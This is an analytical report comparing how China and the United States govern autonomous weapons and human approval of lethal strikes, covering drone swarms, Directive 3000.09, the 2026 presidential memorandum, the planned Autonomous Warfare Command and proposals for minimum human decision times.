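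Xi Jinping told the Politburo on 30 July 2026 that the military should make more use of unmanned intelligent technologies to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He also called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions and said that combat capability was the ultimate criterion for modernisation. Xinhua's Chinese report adds that the party must ensure the gun always obeys its command, but this appears to refer to the loyalty of troops, since it comes in a passage about the political education of officers and soldiers. Neither report mentions whether the machines would need human permission to fire.

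CETC, a state-owned electronics company, claims to have enabled one person to control a swarm of 96 drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a state media video in which CETC engineers say that "even with zero signal", the drones can still complete the mission together, and that they can "operate entirely on their own without human controls".

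If that mission includes attacking targets the drones select themselves, the human is out of the loop, and the design does not use the stop command China's diplomats have promised. The engineers evidently saw this as a selling point. Chinese military analysts would understand why, since jamming in Ukraine has made drones increasingly difficult to control remotely. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, and other experts told the Journal that this has increased the value to the PLA of drones that can carry out orders by themselves.

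But the quotation doesn't make clear what the mission was or what "zero signal" meant. The mission might be reconnaissance, or an attack on a radar that the operator selected before launch. "Zero signal" might mean that the drones had lost contact with their operator but could still communicate with one another. If they couldn't do that either, CETC would have solved the problem that Bradley says holds back current swarms, which would be a remarkable achievement. The institute finds CETC's claims somewhat credible because Chinese civilian firms have also made impressive claims about autonomy, but those firms' claims are weak evidence for CETC's.

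### "If no reply, then…"

Better photographs of the drones wouldn't show whether they can attack without an operator's approval. Suppose each of the 48 drones on a truck carries a camera, a radio, a small computer and an explosive charge. When a drone recognises an enemy radar van, it sends a picture to the operator and waits ten seconds for an answer. Its software has a setting that determines what it does if no answer arrives.

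Suppose a drone has a setting that determines what it does when its operator doesn't answer a request to strike. On "hold", it keeps circling until somebody approves the strike, so there is a human in the loop. On "strike", it attacks unless somebody objects within ten seconds, and the human is only on the loop. The drone looks the same from the outside with either setting, and it behaves the same in a test where the operator answers every request promptly.

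A brigade could set its drones to "hold" during a standoff and switch them to "strike" on the first day of a war. It could also use different settings on different drones. An intelligence agency that captured a drone and read its software would learn that the PLA had the option and how that drone was set that day. A manufacturer might also sell foreign customers a version with different settings from the PLA's.

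A drone's hardware can still rule out some possibilities. A drone with no camera or other sensor for finding targets can only attack a place that somebody gave it. A drone with no radio receiver can't receive approval after launch, so if it also has a camera and software to search for targets, it must make the final choice itself. Most modern drones have both a sensor and a radio, so outsiders have to guess whether they are set to wait for approval.

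Some weapon designs make it easier than others to require human approval during flight. A slow drone that can circle for six hours gives an operator time to approve a strike, while a fast one with four minutes of fuel does not. A force that bought only fast drones would have less use for a rule requiring approval in flight, but it could still have an officer choose each target before launch.

### What would give the setting away

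In 2020, Kania wrote that nobody could assess with high confidence whether, when or to what extent the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. She knew of no direct evidence that it had formally fielded anything that fully met the definition of an "AI weapon" in its own dictionary, although several systems had comparable functions. She also warned that China might reveal some capabilities in order to mislead.

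Outsiders now know much more about what the PLA wants. Kania had to rely mainly on technical papers, exhibitions and scattered reports. Researchers have since read thousands of requests and contract notices and watched armed robots drive through Beijing, so it is now very hard to argue that Chinese interest in autonomous swarms is just talk. But her judgement about fielded weapons still holds. After reading the 9,000 requests, Probasco and colleagues could not tell how far the PLA was succeeding in adopting the technology, and they had no information on how well the systems performed in tests or operations.

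Training records would be the most helpful evidence of whether Chinese drones need an operator's permission to attack. A simulator for drone operators might have a button marked "approve" or one marked "abort", and instructors might grade trainees on how quickly they press it. If operators only practise stopping attacks, that would suggest the drones don't need permission to start them. The PLA might reveal this by accident in a tender for a simulator that lists what should appear on the screen.

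The number of drones per operator is easier to find, but also easier to misread. In 2015, one pilot at the US Navy's postgraduate school controlled 50 drones, then a world record, and a Chinese state company beat it the following year. Those drones could do little more than fly together. Light shows soon used hundreds of drones, which followed a prewritten program and made no decisions about targets.

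The ratio becomes informative only when combined with the number of targets. If CETC's operator takes eight seconds to approve each target, the time needed for a swarm of 96 drones depends on how they divide up:

| Separate targets | Drones per target | Time to approve every target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 24 seconds |
| 12 | 8 | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| 96 | 1 | 12 minutes 48 seconds |

An operator could easily approve each target in an attack on three ships. If an exercise report described one person using 96 drones to hit 96 scattered vehicles within two minutes, either someone had approved the targets before launch or nobody had approved them individually.

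The best sign of China's willingness to let machines make lethal decisions would be what a drone does when it loses its link to its operator. The PLA's GJ-1, an armed reconnaissance drone, can land by itself when it meets unexpected conditions, according to its designer. CETC's engineers claim that their drone swarm would instead complete its mission without a person.

Foreign navies could sometimes observe what a Chinese drone does when it loses its link. If it turned for home every time this happened near Taiwan, that would be decent evidence of its peacetime setting. The navies would still not know whether the crew had orders to change the setting in a war.

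## Is the United States more restrained?

The Pentagon's published policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has never required a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each strike. Western articles about China sometimes claim that it does.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The original 2012 version used the same words. The Arms Control Association pointed out in March 2023 that the revision still didn't explain what level of judgment is appropriate.

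Judgment over the use of force is broader than approval of each shot. An American captain who sends a drone to hunt destroyers in a strait for twelve hours has used some judgment by choosing the place, the time and the type of ship. The directive doesn't forbid him to let the drone choose which ship to sink. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive lays out requirements for such weapons.

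Those requirements are substantial. The navy would have to test the drone against an enemy who adapts, train its operators and give them a clear way to switch it off. Lawyers would have to check that it complied with the laws of war. The drone would have to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it could not, it would have to stop or ask an operator before continuing.

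Three senior officials would also have to approve the drone before formal development, and three before the navy fielded it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the Pentagon's head of research for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. If engineers later made substantial changes to the drone's algorithms or intended targets, it would need both approvals again.

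This review covers weapons that can work with or without human approval. An American unit whose drones had both settings couldn't switch them from "hold" to "strike" on the first day of a war unless the officials had already approved that use. The PLA may have a similar rule, but nobody outside it knows.

Under the 2012 version, if an unmanned aircraft with a semi-autonomous weapon lost its link, for example through jamming, the weapon could not attack targets that no operator had selected. This is about as close as either country has come to publishing a rule for what a drone should do when it loses contact. The 2023 version omits the rule. The omission probably changes little in practice, because a drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed counts as autonomous and needs the senior review anyway.

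Many weapons don't need it:

| Weapon | Autonomous under the directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an operator selected | No | No |
| A ship's guns that shoot down missiles while a sailor can stop them | Yes | No |
| Similar guns that protect a crewless vessel | Yes | No |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Yes | No |
| A drone that hunts any destroyer in a strait | Yes | Yes |
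| The same drone with an optional approval setting | Yes, in one mode | Yes |
| A naval mine | The directive doesn't apply | No |
| A cyber weapon that spreads by itself | The directive doesn't apply | No |

The exemption for defensive guns covers only those that fire at objects, such as missiles and drones, and only if an operator can intervene. A sentry gun that shot at people on its own would need the review. The exclusion of mines is harder to justify on principle, because a mine set off by a ship is a very simple machine that kills without anyone's approval.

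The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", though the rules on human judgment, testing and legal checks would still apply. Deputy secretaries also signed the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, so they can waive the review requirement or rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The policy also binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the policy doesn't apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in American drone strikes abroad, and that no policy on these weapons covers the whole government.

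### An order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No updated version appears to have been public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it.

The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what Trump wants. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, which he defined as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A human on the loop could meet that standard without approving any strikes. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so part of the new American policy may be as secret as the PLA's regulations.

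He justified the memorandum partly by claiming that America's competitors use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He didn't name China and, like Robert Work and Frank Kendall before him, offered no public evidence.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the order put a relatively obscure document at the centre of an argument in Washington about whether the government had adequate limits on AI in war. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six sets of questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff working on harm to civilians. He also asked whether adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an accident, so that an angry ally would close its bases to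 American forces.

In April, the Pentagon had already revised its manual on how American forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition describes a shift from today's systems with a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

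This is very close to the 2022 *PLA Daily* article that described the human on the loop as the trend in command systems. The same sentences in a PLA targeting manual would probably become the most quoted evidence of Chinese intentions. The American sentences come from a chapter on the future, so they are a forecast and don't permit any weapon to do anything today. The manual also warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. Still, the American forecast appears in an official manual and the Chinese one in a newspaper article.

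A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with weapons the United States has had for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, lists the navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the army's Patriot missiles as weapons that can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

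The two statements can both be true if the official didn't count these systems as AI. ARI notes that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules that programmers wrote, while newer software learns from examples. Or the official may not have considered a single interception a "critical operational decision". Chinese promises of human control are open to similar interpretations.

### Thousands of drones and a new command

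In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within about two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Associated Press report *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggested that the programme might force the Pentagon to decide sooner which weapons could kill on their own.

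Autonomy in such a programme can mean only flying without a pilot, but using large numbers of drones creates pressure to automate the other tasks too. CSIS counted three to six people behind a small drone strike in Ukraine. Even with three people per strike, a thousand simultaneous strikes would require 3,000 people. American planners who worry about this reason much like the Chinese researchers who expect drones to outnumber the people available to supervise them.

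On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap machines. Neither the mission statement nor Xi Jinping's call in July for more unmanned technology mentions who will approve strikes.

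It is unclear how much Congress can do about the command. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind requires legislation. But Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the president can create it under an existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The firm thinks Congress may still have to act before the command can get the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants.

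By December, congressional support looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The officials planning the command had written in their memo that if Congress didn't pass a law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### A supplier that refused

Mark Esper argued in 2019 that American companies can choose whom they work with, while Beijing can coerce Chinese ones. A dispute in early 2026 tested his claim about American companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted to keep limits on how the Pentagon could use them, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted no such limits.

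Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work. ARI cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran through Maven, a system that helps them find targets. So Anthropic was objecting to particular uses of its models, whereas Google's employees in 2018 had wanted their company to leave Project Maven altogether.

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and the company sued the Trump administration in March. A federal appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October, according to a headline beside C4ISRNet's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

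Trump's June memorandum made the government's position more general. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the contract rule is widely seen as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

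The case supports part of Esper's argument. An American company refused the government's terms, sued the government and could explain its position in public. RAND's researchers doubted that a large Chinese AI company would do the same. But the refusal hurt the company, and new suppliers may conclude that they are better off not asking for limits.

One company's refusal also can't do much to keep humans in the loop. A drone can recognise a destroyer using image-recognition software much smaller than a model like Claude, and many firms can write such software.

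### Which constraints would hold?

American officials who call China less constrained are usually thinking of the press, Congress and the courts. All three were active in 2026, but they mostly exposed or delayed decisions.

The press was the most effective constraint. Without Bloomberg's reporting, the public might not know that the targeting manual had changed. A president can't easily remove press scrutiny, but he can weaken it by classifying more documents. Publicity alone also doesn't force the Pentagon to change anything.

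Congress has more power than it has used. It could pass a law requiring a human in the loop, or refuse to fund weapons without one. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, so legislators should learn of a new version even if the public doesn't. Nobody has to answer a letter from a single senator, such as Gallego's. The courts can enforce a law that Congress passes, but they have little to enforce while the main rule is an internal policy. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court sided with the Pentagon.

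The Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects showed that internal checks can be weak. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, KJZZ reported. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The Pentagon division that teaches project teams about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest, a shortage that weakens the policy without anyone repealing it.

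The survey shows that the Pentagon can publish a standard and still lack enough people to apply it. It doesn't show that American weapons are firing without adequate control, because some of these projects process surveillance or advise commanders. Outsiders know about the shortage because an independent office asked about it and published the answers, which nobody can do for the PLA.

### Five seconds

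American law sets no minimum time for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds.

ARI bases the figure on research into how quickly people understand what is happening around them. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a basic picture, and after about seven, more time helps little. One of the studies ARI cites measured drivers in automated cars, who have a simpler problem than an officer trying to tell a destroyer from a ferry on a screen.

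ARI's own military example suggests that five seconds is too short. When a Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet in 2003, its operator had less than ten seconds. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't understand and override what the machine recommends. It admits that a five-second minimum only makes judgment possible, and says operators would also need training and better displays.

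The proposal also leaves open whether a drone that gets no answer within five seconds must hold fire or may attack. If it may attack, an operator who looked away for six seconds would miss the chance to intervene. ARI says it wants semi-autonomous weapons to be the norm, which suggests the drone must hold fire, but it also describes the delay as preserving "some possibility of intervention".

Even this modest rule would have large exceptions. Commanders could waive it when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. Defensive weapons that must react at once would be exempt, so a ship with eighteen seconds to stop a missile could still fire automatically. The law would mainly affect offensive weapons such as the hunter drone. A commander who expected jamming would have to ask for an exception beforehand, which would at least identify someone responsible for the decision.

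### What people in each country think

Polls don't show an obvious difference in willingness between the Chinese and American publics. Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in late 2018 and around the end of 2020, found majorities against autonomous weapons in both countries. But the campaign opposes these weapons, and online polls in China tend to reach educated people in cities. Respondents were also judging such weapons in general, not their use in a specific situation such as an approaching enemy fleet.

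RAND found that Americans become more willing to accept these weapons when their side is losing. This would be a better basis for comparison, but RAND surveyed only Americans, and Chinese respondents might well react the same way. There appears to be no published poll of PLA officers to compare with American officers' views, and a Chinese officer might hesitate to answer honestly if asked about disobeying or delaying an order to fire.

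Public opinion also matters less in China, where voters can't remove a leader who ignores it. A majority of Americans has some influence through Congress, but Congress hasn't passed a law requiring human approval of lethal decisions.

### The two countries side by side

The last column shows how well the evidence supports each entry about China.

| Question | United States | China | Evidence on China |
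|---|---|---|---|
| Published military policy | Directive 3000.09; update ordered in June 2026 | None; diplomatic papers call for human control | Documented |
| Must a person approve each strike? | No | No public rule | Unknown |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Three officials, twice, with exemptions and a waiver | No public procedure | Unknown |
| Outside scrutiny | Congress, its watchdog, courts and the press | No free press, independent courts or opposition party | Documented |
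| Known programmes | Replicator; a planned Autonomous Warfare Command | Drone swarms, armed robots and targeting software | Documented |
| Weapons able to strike without approval | In service for missile defence | Some probably could, at least after a software change | Inferred |
| Nuclear use | Humans decide, under the 2024 statement with China | Humans decide, under the same statement | Documented |

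The nuclear row rests on a statement that Joe Biden made with Xi. The public text of Trump's June memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it neither confirms nor withdraws that commitment.

The two countries differ most clearly in transparency. Anyone can read the American directive and criticize its exemptions. China has published no equivalent, so its rules could be stricter than the American ones or looser, or it may have none.

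The evidence doesn't establish that either country is more willing to let machines make lethal decisions. The United States permits weapons to strike without human approval if the weapons pass a review, and China's diplomats accept such weapons if people can suspend them at any time. The Chinese standard is stricter on paper, but it doesn't bind the PLA. American forces have automated missile defences, and their leaders want far more drones. AI is also expected to initiate more actions, according to their targeting manual. These facts alone give no reason to think the United States is more reluctant than China.

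Scrutiny could still make American officials more reluctant in practice. An under secretary who approves a hunter drone knows that if it sinks a ferry, reporters may find his signature and a congressional committee may ask him to explain it. His Chinese counterpart answers only to the party, which might punish him more severely but could also keep the incident secret. This argument is probably the best part of the case that Work and his successors made, but it depends on outsiders being able to find out what the Pentagon has allowed. The unpublished targeting manual and the classified annex both make that harder.
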